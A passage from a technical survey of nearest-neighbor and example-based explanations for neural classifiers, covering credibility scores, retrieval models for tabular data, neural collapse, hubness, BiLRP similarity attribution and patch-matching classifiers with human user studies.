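In the census data, the model predicts with high probability but low credibility that a 30-year-old manual worker earns more than \$50,000. Her record lists capital gains of 99,999. The five nearest cases list the same amount but otherwise differ in age, occupation and schooling. Their weights range from 0.460 to 0.883, compared with 0.999 for the transport worker's neighbors. All five support the prediction, but the data contains few people like her.

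To test the measure on unfamiliar inputs, Card and colleagues trained both models on six of the seven forest types in Covertype and tested them on the seventh. Both models labeled nearly all of these inputs spruce/fir. The inputs' average credibility was 0.9 under the softmax model, where it was computed from the model's probabilities, and 0.2 under the averaging model. Ordinary inputs should average about 0.5, so the softmax model scored the unknown forest type as more typical of a known type than ordinary inputs are.

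The advantage was smaller in other tests. When models trained on clothing images received handwritten digits, both models gave low credibility to the vast majority, though the averaging model's scores were closer to zero. When models trained on CIFAR-10 received a different collection of small photographs, the two models' scores were quite similar. The improvement also seems to come from the new score rather than from averaging itself. Card and colleagues note that their model, too, assigns high probabilities to out-of-domain inputs, and on ordinary clothing images the two models behaved almost identically when both used probability as the score.

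### From neighbourhood components analysis to the Nadaraya-Watson head

Learning an embedding by letting each example's neighbors predict its label goes back to neighbourhood components analysis, which Goldberger and colleagues introduced in 2004. *Revisiting Nearest Neighbor for Tabular Data* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives its formulas. The method uses the same weights, $e^{-d^2}$ divided by their sum, and also excludes the example itself. It learns a linear projection instead of a neural network, so it can stretch, rotate and compress the feature space but can't bend it. It trained with a weighted vote but classified new inputs with the plain k-nearest-neighbor rule. Ye and colleagues tested a modernized linear version, and its average rank among six methods on 27 datasets improved from 3.19 to 2.96 when they replaced that rule with the weighted vote.

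Matching networks, which Vinyals and colleagues published in 2016, apply a similar weighted average to classes that were absent from the training data. The user supplies a few labeled examples of each new class, which together form the support set, and the model takes a weighted average of their labels.

Wang and Sabuncu (2022), in *A Flexible Nadaraya-Watson Head Can Offer Explainable and Calibrated Classification*, brought the support set back to ordinary image classification. Their "head", the final part of a network, weights cases by $e^{-d/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is a constant they usually set to 1. Because the distance is not squared, weights fall more slowly at long range than under Card and colleagues' rule. A case at distance 3 has a weight of 0.05 here and 0.0001 under theirs. For the six cases, Wang and Sabuncu's head gives cat 50.8%, and the label is again settled only after the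 fifth case.

Because the head has no parameters of its own, a user can change the support set after training. Wang and Sabuncu tried the full training set, a random sample, the average vectors of clusters within each class, and the real images closest to those averages. The last option avoids the counting problem when there is one image per class, because the nearest image has the largest weight and no other image can add weight to a competing label. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, this smaller support set raised the error rate only from 27.6% to 27.8%. The user gets a short explanation of the label, but the image shown is a typical member of its class and may look less like the query than many training images that the model no longer uses.

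The full-store version had a lower error rate than an ordinary final layer on the same type of network for aircraft models (39.9% against 49.4%), flowers and birds, but a slightly higher one for dog breeds and CIFAR-100. Its predicted probabilities were also much closer to its actual accuracy on some tasks. On birds, the average gap was 3.3 points, compared with 20.2 for the ordinary layer. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that adjusts all the scores by one constant chosen on held-out data, removes most of that advantage. With this correction, the ordinary layer's gap on birds was 2.7 points and the one-per-class cluster version's was 2.5.

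A weighted average also makes it easy to calculate what one case contributes. If case $s$ has a normalized weight of $w_s$ and a label vector $\vec{y}_s$, removing it from the store changes the prediction $f$ to

$$f_{-s} = \frac{f - w_s \vec{y}_s}{1 - w_s}$$

Removing the nearest cat from the six cases lowers the probability of cat from 50.5% to 32.0%, and removing the nearest dog raises it to 66.8%. Wang and Sabuncu define a case's support influence as the resulting change in the loss. Computing this influence requires the query's true label, so it can help a developer debug known errors but can't explain predictions on unlabeled inputs. It is exact when a case is deleted from the store and the embeddings stay fixed, but it doesn't cover changes to the embeddings that could result from retraining without the case.

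### Retrieval models for tables

Decision-tree methods have long tended to work better than neural networks on tables of numbers and categories, such as loan records or sales data. Two neural models that retrieve training rows narrowed the gap, and they use the labels in quite different ways.

TabR, which Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues (2023) introduced in *TabR*, retrieves the 96 nearest rows and weights them by squared distance. It then adds information from them to the network's own vector for the query, $\tilde{x}$, and passes the result through further layers, written here as $G$:

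$$\hat{y} = G\Big(\tilde{x} + \sum_{i=1}^{96} \alpha_i \big[\, W(y_i) + T(k - k_i) \,\big]\Big)$$

$W(y_i)$ is a learned vector for the label of row $i$, and $k$ and $k_i$ are the vectors that the model compares to find neighbors. The term $T(k - k_i)$ is a learned correction for the difference between the two rows. If the nearest house on record is smaller than the one in question, the correction can adjust for the difference in size. This is closer than a plain vote to the adaptation that Aamodt and Plaza expected of case-based reasoning.

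The correction and the later layers make the explanation less direct. If every case is labeled "cat", a weighted average must give cat a probability of 100%. TabR could still output "dog", because the query's own features also affect the prediction separately from the retrieved cases. The 96 rows and their weights are therefore not a complete explanation, even if the user sees all of them.

Gorishniy and colleagues report that removing the neighbors' labels from TabR reduced its performance to about the level of a simple network without retrieval. On California house prices, that simple network had an error of 0.499, plain nearest neighbors 0.588 and the basic version of TabR 0.403. These errors are averages over many inputs, so they don't show how much the neighbors contributed to any one prediction. Gorishniy and colleagues left interpreting predictions through the retrieved rows to future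 work.

ModernNCA, Ye and colleagues' update of neighbourhood components analysis, keeps the plain average. It replaces the linear projection with a neural network and uses unsquared distance by default. During training, it searches for each minibatch's neighbors in a random subset of the data, which worked better than searching all of it. At prediction time, it averages the labels of the whole training set, which gives a probability for each class in classification and a weighted mean of the training values in regression. The model therefore can't predict a price above the highest in its training set, whereas TabR can.

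Ye and colleagues tested ModernNCA on 300 datasets and found it significantly better than TabR on 123 and tied with it on 108. Against CatBoost, a leading tree method, it won on 114 and tied on 81. ModernNCA seemed to achieve most of the accuracy of retrieval while still predicting with a simple average.

Later comparisons are less favorable. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, selected 51 datasets by hand from 1,053 and started a public ranking that included ModernNCA but not TabR among its first 16 models. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess. A default random forest, another tree method, has a rating of 1,000, and a lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of 91%. A 2026 table in *Thinking in Depth* (2026) lists these ratings on the same 51 datasets:

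| Model | Elo |
|---|---|
| TabFM, default settings | 1,883 |
| TabPFN-3, default settings | 1,729 |
| RealMLP, tuned and ensembled | 1,558 |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,483 |
| ModernNCA, tuned and ensembled | 1,437 |
| ModernNCA, default settings | 1,279 |

ModernNCA and LightGBM, a tree method, have overlapping uncertainty ranges, so the two may be about equal. Ye and colleagues had found ModernNCA ahead of LightGBM. The choice of data may explain part of the difference, since only 39 of the 300 datasets in the earlier collection met Erickson and colleagues' criteria.

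The gap to the top is much larger. On these ratings, TabFM would beat ModernNCA about 93% of the time. TabFM and TabPFN-3 are tabular foundation models, which learn from a huge number of other tables, often synthetic, and then take a new table's labeled rows as input without further training. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), Prior Labs' report on its own model, notes that TabArena's top ten now consists entirely of such models and automated systems that combine many methods.

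These models also consult labeled training rows whenever they predict. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a recent study of such models' internal workings found that differently built models all "implement simple similarity-based readouts". They might therefore be related to the nearest-neighbor rule, but a similarity-based readout need not be a plain average of labels. In Cheng and colleagues' model, the labels enter as learned vectors and mix with the features before and during 12 layers of comparisons between rows, so the model does not compute its output as a single weighted sum of the original labels.

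## Where the similarity comes from and what it hides

When a model predicts with a weighted average of training labels, a user can check how much each case contributed. But the weights depend on distances computed by an ordinary neural network, which is as hard to interpret as any other. Card and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest using a network with attention, which would let a user see which words mattered when the model compared two sentences. Attention weights also need to be verified, so the difficulty would remain.

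### Neighbors that repeat the network's answer

Suppose a network mistakes a dog for a cat because the dog is lying on a sofa, where the training photographs mostly show cats. The processing that causes the mistake also places the dog's embedding among those of cats, so its nearest neighbors are cats. Because they come from the same computation as the answer, these neighbors are not independent evidence for it, though a user may take them as support.

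Papyan, Han and Donoho described an extreme form of this clustering in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). They trained three types of image network on seven datasets and kept training them after they had almost stopped making mistakes on the training images. The last-layer embeddings of each class converged on a single point, the class mean. The class means spread out symmetrically, with equal and maximally wide angles between them, and the weights of the final classifier lined up with them. The network came close to choosing the class with the nearest mean. These four changes together are called neural collapse.

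Collapse leaves little to distinguish one case from another within a class. Let $\mu$ be the class mean and $\varepsilon_i$ the difference between case $i$ and that mean. The squared distance from a query $h$ to the case is

$$\lVert h - h_i \rVert^2 = \lVert h - \mu \rVert^2 - 2\,(h - \mu)\cdot\varepsilon_i + \lVert \varepsilon_i \rVert^2$$

Only the last two terms differ between cases of the same class, and both go to zero as the class collapses. If the query is at distance 1 from the cat mean and every stored cat is within 0.001 of that mean, all the cats' weights lie between 0.3671 and 0.3686. One of them is still the nearest, but being nearest gives it almost no extra weight in the vote.

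In a fully collapsed store with $n_c$ cases in class $c$, the weighted vote depends only on the class means and class sizes:

$$P(c) = \frac{n_c\, e^{-\lVert h - \mu_c \rVert^2}}{\sum_{c'} n_{c'}\, e^{-\lVert h - \mu_{c'} \rVert^2}}$$

When the classes are equally large, the neighbors indicate the class with the nearest mean, which is also the class the network predicts. Their agreement with the network is therefore guaranteed and isn't evidence that the prediction is correct.

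Real networks often stop well short of this limit. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that in the 2020 experiments the ratio of within-class to between-class variance was about 0.0001 on MNIST but above 1 on a reduced version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) argues that standard training may not produce collapse. In *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026), an index of within-class variation was 22.5 and 96.4 on two datasets after ordinary training, but 4.5 and 7.5 after supervised contrastive learning, which explicitly pulls examples of the same class together. Card and colleagues' loss does this too, so their embeddings may collapse further than an ordinary network's. In their census example, the five neighbors with weights of 0.999 all lie within about 0.03 of the query.

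Collapse is also mainly a property of training data. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that, on CIFAR-10, collapse did not carry over to test images. The store usually consists of training examples, so its cases can be tightly clustered even when the queries are not.

The small differences that remain can still be informative. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a network on the five merged labels until its embeddings appeared to collapse. They then split each merged class into two clusters without using the original labels, and trained a simple classifier on the result. The classifier identified the original ten classes with 93% accuracy on test images, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels.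 The embeddings still distinguished airplanes from dogs, although the two had shared a label during training.

### Choosing a layer and a distance

A nearest-neighbor search recovers only part of this finer structure. In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) randomly merged the classes of existing datasets into two and trained networks on the merged labels. For each correctly classified test example, they checked whether the most similar training example came from the same original class, or subclass. In a separate test without merging, they checked whether the most similar training example belonged to the class the network predicted. The table gives averages over their experiments, whose results varied widely.

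| Method of comparison | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, raw input | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| Euclidean distance, last hidden layer | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | 87.1% | 73.8% |
| Dot product, last hidden layer | 57.9% | 28.4% |
| Cosine of gradients | 99.6% | 75.3% |

Comparing examples by their last hidden layer retrieved the right class far more often than comparing raw inputs, but was no better at retrieving the right subclass. If a network has learned "animal", the example retrieved to explain its answer for a cat may therefore be a frog. Using all the layers helped with subclasses, but that method failed a basic test of faithfulness because it ranked examples too similarly for trained and untrained networks. The best results came from comparing gradients, the directions in which training on each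 example would move the network's parameters. The gradient calculation uses the label, which probably helps explain the nearly perfect score for classes.

The dot product did badly because it rewards long vectors. Suppose a query has the embedding (1, 1) and the store holds three cases.

| Case | Euclidean distance | Cosine | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | **0.50** | 0.95 | 1.5 |
| (2, 2) | 1.41 | **1.00** | 4 |
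| (5, 0) | 4.12 | 0.71 | **5** |

Dot product, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can each retrieve a different case. If the developer normalizes every vector to length 1, all three give the same ranking, because the dot product then equals the cosine and the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine. Normalizing assumes that a vector's length carries no useful information about similarity.

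The best layer depends on the task. In *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on five layers of the image network VGG-16 to recognize the faces of 605 people. Accuracy was 62% at layer 17 and 19% at layer 31, the last layer before VGG-16's own classifier. They attribute the drop to the top layers having specialized in the network's original task.

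The distance formula affects results even without a neural network. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) built a detector that finds factory defects by comparing a product's image pixel by pixel with images of normal products. Changing only the software that resized the images raised the share of missed defects from 4% to 26%, because the distance had depended on fine detail that the new software smoothed away. The drop in performance was larger when they used absolute pixel differences instead of squared ones, and smaller when they used fourth powers, which emphasize large local differences.

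Large stores also require choosing a method of approximate search. Papernot and McDaniel used hashing, but many programs link each case to others near it and follow the links toward the query. Both methods can miss the true nearest case. According to *Down with the Hierarchy* (2024), searches that follow links run faster because of hubs, which are cases that appear among the neighbors of very many others. Hubs are less desirable when the retrieved cases are used as explanations.

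### Cases that turn up everywhere

Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, counted how often each example appeared among the five nearest neighbors of the others in its dataset. The average is always five. Without hubs, the most frequent 1% of examples would appear slightly more than twice as often as average, and fewer than 1% would never appear. The counts were much more uneven in four networks' embeddings of ImageNet photographs.

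| Network | Frequency of the top 1%, relative to average | Examples that never appear |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 12.6 times | 20% |
| InceptionV3 | 5.7 times | 20% |
| DINOv2 | 4.4 times | 10% |
| DINOv3 | 8.0 times | 20% |

For bedroom photographs in VGG16's embeddings, the most frequent 1% of images appeared as nearest neighbors about 83 times each, and 31% never appeared. If queries resemble the stored images, a user of such a system would keep seeing the same few cases and rarely or never see a large part of the store.

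Hubs arise from the geometry of high-dimensional data. Two independent random vectors with many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so by Pythagoras' theorem

$$\lVert x - y \rVert^2 \approx \lVert x \rVert^2 + \lVert y \rVert^2$$

If $x$ is the query, its length is the same in every comparison, so the nearest case is whichever $y$ lies closest to the center of the data. That case is a hub, the nearest neighbor of almost any query. Embeddings are not random vectors, but Salvy and colleagues explain that something similar happens wherever some regions are denser than others, because neighbors tend to lie toward the denser side. Collecting more data doesn't fix this, and if a hub is deleted, the next most central case replaces it.

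*Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) adds that when all distances are nearly equal, a little noise can change which case is nearest, and hubs need not be close in any meaningful sense. *scikit-hubness* (2019) notes that hubs may also affect predictions by spreading their labels too widely.

One remedy gives each stored case its own multiplier. If $\mu_i$ now stands for the average distance from case $i$ to its nearest neighbors, and $\bar\mu$ for the average of these values over the store, the search uses

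$$d'(q, i) = d(q, i)\,\sqrt{\bar\mu / \mu_i}$$

A case in a crowded region has a small $\mu_i$, so the correction increases its distance from other cases. If its neighbors are half as far away as usual, a distance of 0.8 becomes 1.13. Salvy and colleagues found that repeating this adjustment until all the $\mu_i$ are equal reduced the average frequency of the top 1% from 8.8 times the mean to 1.7, and left almost no example unused. Normalizing the vectors to length 1 reduced it only to 6.0. Other studies they cite found that such corrections improve nearest-neighbor classification. But a developer who corrects only the displayed neighbors would show cases that differ from those used in the vote.

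### Tracing a similarity back to the pixels

All these choices affect which case the system retrieves, but none of them shows what the case has in common with the query. Eberle and colleagues designed BiLRP to answer that for similarities that are dot products of two embeddings. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from one number in an embedding and divides it among the neurons of the layer below according to how much each contributed, then repeats this until it reaches the pixels. The contribution of neuron $j$ to neuron $k$ in the layer above is

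$$c_{jk} = a_j\,\big(w_{jk} + \gamma \max(w_{jk}, 0)\big)$$

where $a_j$ is the output of neuron $j$, $w_{jk}$ is the weight of the connection between the two, and $\gamma$ is a setting that gives positive connections extra weight. Each neuron $k$ passes its own share down in proportion to these contributions, so the share of neuron $j$ in embedding number $m$ is

$$R_{jm} = \sum_k R_{km}\,\frac{c_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} c_{j'k}}$$

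BiLRP does this for every number in both embeddings. It then scores each pair of pixels, $i$ in the first image and $i'$ in the second, by multiplying their shares and adding up the products:

$$R_{ii'} = \sum_m R_{im}\, R'_{i'm}$$

Take two photographs, each showing a cat's ear and a sofa, with embeddings (4, 3) and (2, 5). Their dot product is 23. Suppose LRP divides the first photograph's 4 into 3 for the ear and 1 for the sofa, and gives the sofa all of the 3. In the second photograph, the ear gets all of the 2, and the 5 divides into 1 for the ear and 4 for the sofa. The pair scores are then:

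| | Ear, second photo | Sofa, second photo |
|---|---|---|
| Ear, first photo | 6 | 0 |
| Sofa, first photo | 5 | 12 |

The entries add up to 23, and more than half of the similarity comes from matching one sofa with the other. Adding up each row gives a heatmap for the first photograph, with 6 on the ear and 17 on the sofa. Adding up each column gives one for the second photograph, with values of 11 and 12. Heatmaps are easier to read, but they don't show which parts matched each other.

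To test BiLRP against a known answer, Eberle and colleagues trained a small network to count the matching digits in two six-digit sequences. BiLRP's scores were closer to the true matches than those of three simpler methods. On VGG-16, BiLRP often linked eyes, ears and noses, but some results were unexpected. In one pair of photographs where two large animals seemed the obvious match, the similarity came from a small white calf at the side.

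Kauffmann and colleagues applied BiLRP to networks trained without class labels. Training without labels, or even without real images, keeps an embedding from learning from the labels it will later retrieve, but the embedding can still rely on shortcuts. PubMedCLIP, a medical image network, placed X-rays of COVID-19 patients close together because of text printed on the scans. A classifier built on its embeddings wrongly flagged 40% of the COVID-negative scans from the more varied of two data sources. CLIP, a general-purpose network, matched two garbage trucks by a logo in the corner of the photographs. When the researchers added the logo to every truck image, the accuracy of a classifier using CLIP's embeddings fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. That drop is better evidence than the heatmap alone because it shows that the logo affected predictions. These were ordinary classifiers, but a neighbor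 search in the same embeddings would use the same similarities.

BiLRP shows where two images match and not what matches there, so a high score for two ears could reflect their shape or their color. The scores are guaranteed to add up to the similarity only in networks without bias terms (constants added at each layer), and many different divisions would have the same total. The method also explains dot products, while Card and colleagues use squared distance:

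$$\lVert h - h' \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 + \lVert h' \rVert^2 - 2\, h \cdot h'$$

The pair scores account for the last term and leave out the lengths of the vectors. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes integrated Jacobians, a related method for text that replaces LRP's rules with the network's sensitivities along a path of interpolated inputs. Systems that match image patches during retrieval make part of the comparison visible from the start, although a network still produces the patch vectors.

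### Retrieval without a chosen distance

*Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation* (Ghosh, Harikumar and Rana, 2025) avoids choosing a distance measure by briefly retraining the network for each query. The method borrows from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker trains a network to give a chosen answer whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger.

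The method first computes a trigger that barely changes the network's output for the query. It then adds a dummy class to the network and retrains the final layer for one pass through the data. For this retraining, the method labels the query with the trigger as the dummy class. The query without the trigger keeps its label, and so do training images with or without the trigger. Finally, the method adds the trigger to every stored image and ranks the images by their probability of belonging to the dummy class. An image counts as similar to the query if the trigger affects it in the same way.

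Ghosh and colleagues tested their method by darkening 200 training images or adding noise to them, then checking whether each search still ranked the original first. The new method performed about as well as Euclidean distance and cosine on unaltered images, but on all four datasets it found the original more reliably when the images were darkened or noisy. All three methods failed when the images were altered adversarially.

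They also asked two AI models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which method's neighbors looked most like the query. The models chose the new method's neighbors for 76.5% to 97% of queries, depending on the dataset and network. This is weak evidence, because the published prompt identified which images came from the "proposed method". Even a fair comparison would have measured how plausible the neighbors were, not how faithful.

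The method replaces one set of choices with another. The developer must still choose the trigger's strength and the amount of retraining, and too much retraining made the neighbors less relevant. Retraining for every query is also expensive. Since the main version changes only the final layer, an image's score for the dummy class, before its conversion to a probability, is a weighted sum of the numbers in its embedding:

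$$s_i = w \cdot h(x_i + \tau) + b$$

Here $\tau$ is the trigger, and $w$ and $b$ come from the retraining. The method no longer needs a fixed distance, but it takes the embedding $h$ from the original network and still doesn't explain why that network gives two images similar embeddings.

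## Re-ranking neighbors by matching image patches

A search that compares whole images can retrieve an image of the wrong object because the backgrounds match. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) describes a nearest-neighbor classifier that labeled a photograph of an ibex, a wild goat, "parachute". The clouds and blue sky behind the animal resembled those in parachute photographs. BiLRP can reveal such a match only after the search. Nguyen and colleagues built two classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, that compare small patches of the images before choosing a label, and both labeled the ibex correctly.

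### Fifty candidates and twenty votes

Both classifiers begin with an ordinary neighbor search. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, turns the query into a vector of 2,048 numbers, and the program finds the 50 training images closest to it by cosine distance. The network's last convolutional layer also gives a vector for each square of a 7-by-7 grid, so each image has 49 patches and any two images have 2,401 possible patch pairs.

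For each of the 50 candidates, the program picks five patch pairs and computes a score from them. It sorts the candidates by this score and outputs the most common class among the top 20. The confidence score is the share of those 20 in that class.

The user sees up to five of the top-ranked images from the predicted class, with boxes around the five matched patches in each. Nguyen and colleagues found that nine or more pairs cluttered the display and three gave too little information. Using only five pairs hardly affects accuracy. EMD-Corr scored 74.9% on ImageNet with five pairs and 74.6% with all 2,401. On CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, it scored 85.0% with five pairs and 85.4% with all of them.

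### Two ways to match patches

EMD-Corr uses the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one set of piles of earth into another. Each patch gets a pile whose size depends on how similar the patch is to the other image as a whole. If $d_{ij}$ is the cosine distance between patch $i$ of the query and patch $j$ of the candidate, the program looks for the flows $f_{ij}$ that minimize

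$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j} d_{ij} f_{ij}$$

No flow can be negative, the flows add up to 1, and each patch sends or receives an amount equal to its pile. Suppose each image has just two patches, a head and some sky. The query's piles are 0.7 for the head and 0.3 for the sky, and the candidate's are 0.6 and 0.4.

| From query to candidate | Distance | Flow | Distance × flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head to head | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
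| Head to sky | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Sky to sky | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Sky to head | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The full distance is 0.24. EMD-Corr keeps only the pairs with the largest flows and, according to the paper's appendix, sums distance times flow over those pairs to get the score. If it kept two pairs here, the score would be 0.15.

Dropping the other pairs means the formula can rank a candidate as closer even though its patches match less well. For example, five pairs that each have a flow of 0.1 and a distance of 0.2 add up to 0.10, while five that each have a flow of 0.04 and a distance of 0.4 add up to 0.08, so the second candidate ranks as closer. The main text describes the score differently, as a sum over the five flow weights.

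CHM-Corr finds the matches with Convolutional Hough Matching, a separate network trained to locate corresponding points in two images. The network compares every position in one image with every position in the other, then looks for matches that share the same shift and change of size. If the beak, wing and tail have all moved the same distance to the left, those three matches support one another, while a match between the beak and a twig in another corner gets little support.

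The program uses this network to find a counterpart for the center of each query patch. It discards query patches with little similarity to the candidate's whole-image vector. It then computes the cosine similarity between the ResNet-50 vectors of each remaining patch and its match, and adds up the five highest values.

Both methods are slow. For 1,000 ImageNet queries, a fast implementation of the plain search took 17 seconds. Re-ranking took about 37 minutes with EMD-Corr and almost three hours with CHM-Corr.

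### Accuracy on ordinary and unusual images

Nguyen and colleagues compared the two methods with ResNet-50's own classifier and with a plain vote among the 20 nearest images, using the same ResNet-50 features for all four. ImageNet-ReaL has the same photographs as ImageNet but better labels. ImageNet-R contains mostly artworks, and ImageNet Sketch contains black-and-white drawings. DAmageNet images have small alterations that cause classifiers to mislabel them, and each Adversarial Patch image includes a round sticker designed to make ResNet-50 label the image "toaster".

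| Test images | ResNet-50 | Plain neighbors | EMD-Corr | CHM-Corr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 74.77% | 74.93% | 74.40% |
| ImageNet-ReaL | 83.04% | 82.05% | 82.32% | 81.97% |
| ImageNet-R | 36.17% | 36.18% | 37.75% | 37.62% |
| ImageNet Sketch | 24.09% | 24.72% | 25.36% | 25.61% |
| DAmageNet | 5.93% | 7.59% | 8.16% | 8.10% |
| Adversarial Patch | 55.04% | 59.30% | 59.43% | 59.86% |
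| CUB birds | 85.83% | 85.46% | 84.98% | 83.27% |

Compared with ResNet-50, the patch methods gained between 1.3 and 4.8 points on the four unusual collections and lost between 0.7 and 1.7 points on the two versions of ImageNet. Not all of these gains came from patch matching. On Adversarial Patch, the plain neighbor vote alone gained 4.3 points, and re-ranking added at most 0.6. On ImageNet-R, the plain vote gained nothing, so the whole improvement came from re-ranking. The stickers in Adversarial Patch targeted ResNet-50's classifier, so these results do not show how the patch methods would do against an attack on the patch matching itself.

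The choice of patches matters more than the number. When EMD-Corr weighted every patch equally, its accuracy on birds fell from 85.0% to 79.7%. Nguyen and colleagues also replaced CHM-Corr's automatically chosen patches with five body parts that bird guides use, such as the beak and tail. Accuracy fell from 83.3% to 81.5%, and using 15 body parts raised it only to 82.3%. The automatic choices sometimes include background, which can look irrelevant to a bird expert but may improve accuracy because different species live in different surroundings.

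### Neighbors compared with heatmaps

In an earlier paper, *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, the group compared how well neighbors and heatmaps help people spot a classifier's mistakes (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021). Heatmaps color the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to the prediction. The researchers asked 320 lay users whether labels from ResNet-34, a smaller network, were correct. All users saw the label and its confidence score. Some also saw one of three kinds of heatmap, and others saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class. The network had classified a third of the test images correctly and misclassified the rest, half of which were adversarial examples.

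| Display | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbors | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Showing people neighbors gave the best result on ImageNet but one of the worst on dog breeds. Adversarial images help explain the difference. On unaltered dog photographs, weighted by how often each kind occurs in practice, people with neighbors reached 82.9%. A rule that accepted every label above a certain confidence reached 81.1%, and the groups without neighbors did worse than that. On adversarial dog images, the neighbors often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, and people tended to accept the wrong label.

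People did about as well with the heatmap of the most prominent object as with GradCAM, even though the program that produced the heatmap did not use the classifier. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that user performance cannot establish faithfulness. The neighbors in this study were not part of the classifier's computation either. The researchers retrieved them after the prediction, and only from the predicted class, so even a wrong label was shown with three images that appeared to support it.

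### Neighbors with and without boxes

In the 2022 study, the displayed images were among those whose votes produced the predictions. Nguyen and colleagues recruited 709 lay users, about 60 for each combination of method and dataset. Each user judged 30 predictions from one classifier. They sampled equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, so a user who accepted every prediction would score about 50%. Before each question, users saw three training images of the predicted class for ImageNet, or six for birds.

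For each dataset, two groups saw the images that EMD-Corr or CHM-Corr had retrieved, with the boxes hidden. The ResNet-50 group saw only the label and confidence score. The last two columns split the bird results by whether the classifier was wrong or right.

| Display | ImageNet-ReaL | Birds | Wrong labels rejected (birds) | Correct labels accepted (birds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no explanation | 81.6% | 65.5% | 41.2% | 89.8% |
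| Plain neighbors | 75.8% | 64.8% | 33.2% | 96.3% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes hidden | 77.7% | 64.1% | 35.4% | 92.9% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes shown | 78.9% | 67.6% | 50.3% | 84.9% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes hidden | 77.6% | 65.7% | 38.8% | 92.7% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes shown | 77.2% | 69.7% | 53.5% | 86.0% |

Showing the boxes made no significant difference on ImageNet, but on birds, CHM-Corr's boxes raised accuracy by four points. These comparisons are easy to interpret because the groups with and without boxes judged the same classifier. On ImageNet, people did best with no explanation, but that result is harder to interpret because the groups judged different classifiers, and ResNet-50's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

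The boxes worked largely by making people more skeptical. With CHM-Corr's boxes, users' rejection rate for wrong labels rose by about 15 percentage points, but their acceptance rate for correct labels fell by about 7. This raises overall accuracy when half the labels are wrong, but CHM-Corr labels 83.3% of bird photographs correctly. If people accepted and rejected labels at the same rates on that mix, their accuracy would be about 80.5% with the boxes and 83.7% without them, compared with 83.3% if they accepted every label.

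Nguyen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the skepticism. Patch matching may retrieve more varied images, which provide more evidence against a wrong label. Users may also lose confidence when they see that the classifier matched uninformative background. This loss of confidence is reasonable, but it can lead users to reject a correct label.

They also calculated how well people and classifiers would do as a team. In this arrangement, the program accepts a label automatically if its confidence reaches a threshold and passes the rest to a person. If the program handles a share $X$ of the images, the team's accuracy is

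$$\text{acc}_{\text{team}} = X\,\text{acc}_{\text{AI}} + (1 - X)\,\text{acc}_{\text{human}}$$

| Classifier | ImageNet-ReaL, AI alone | ImageNet-ReaL, team | Birds, AI alone | Birds, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.1% | 88.6% | 87.4% | 87.5% |
| Plain neighbors | 86.0% | 87.2% | 87.4% | 86.7% |
| EMD-Corr | 85.9% | 88.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| CHM-Corr | 85.4% | 87.9% | 85.5% | 86.3% |

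"AI alone" here means using a confidence threshold to decide whether each label is correct. Teams beat this by an average of 2.1 points on ImageNet and 0.02 points on birds. The appendix claims that teams consistently beat the classifiers alone, but on birds two of the four teams did not. The best team on both datasets used ResNet-50, which gave people no explanation.

In a later study, *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) let users choose which patches CHM-Corr compared and see how its prediction changed. Eighteen machine-learning experts made 1,400 judgments about bird labels. They were 73.6% accurate with this control and 72.7% accurate with fixed boxes, a difference that was not significant. Changing the patches tests their role more directly than looking at boxes does, but people could misread the result. When a wrong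 label stayed the same after they changed the patches, they recognized it as wrong only 52.6% of the time, perhaps because they took the lack of change as a sign that it was right.

### Comparing the query with several likely classes

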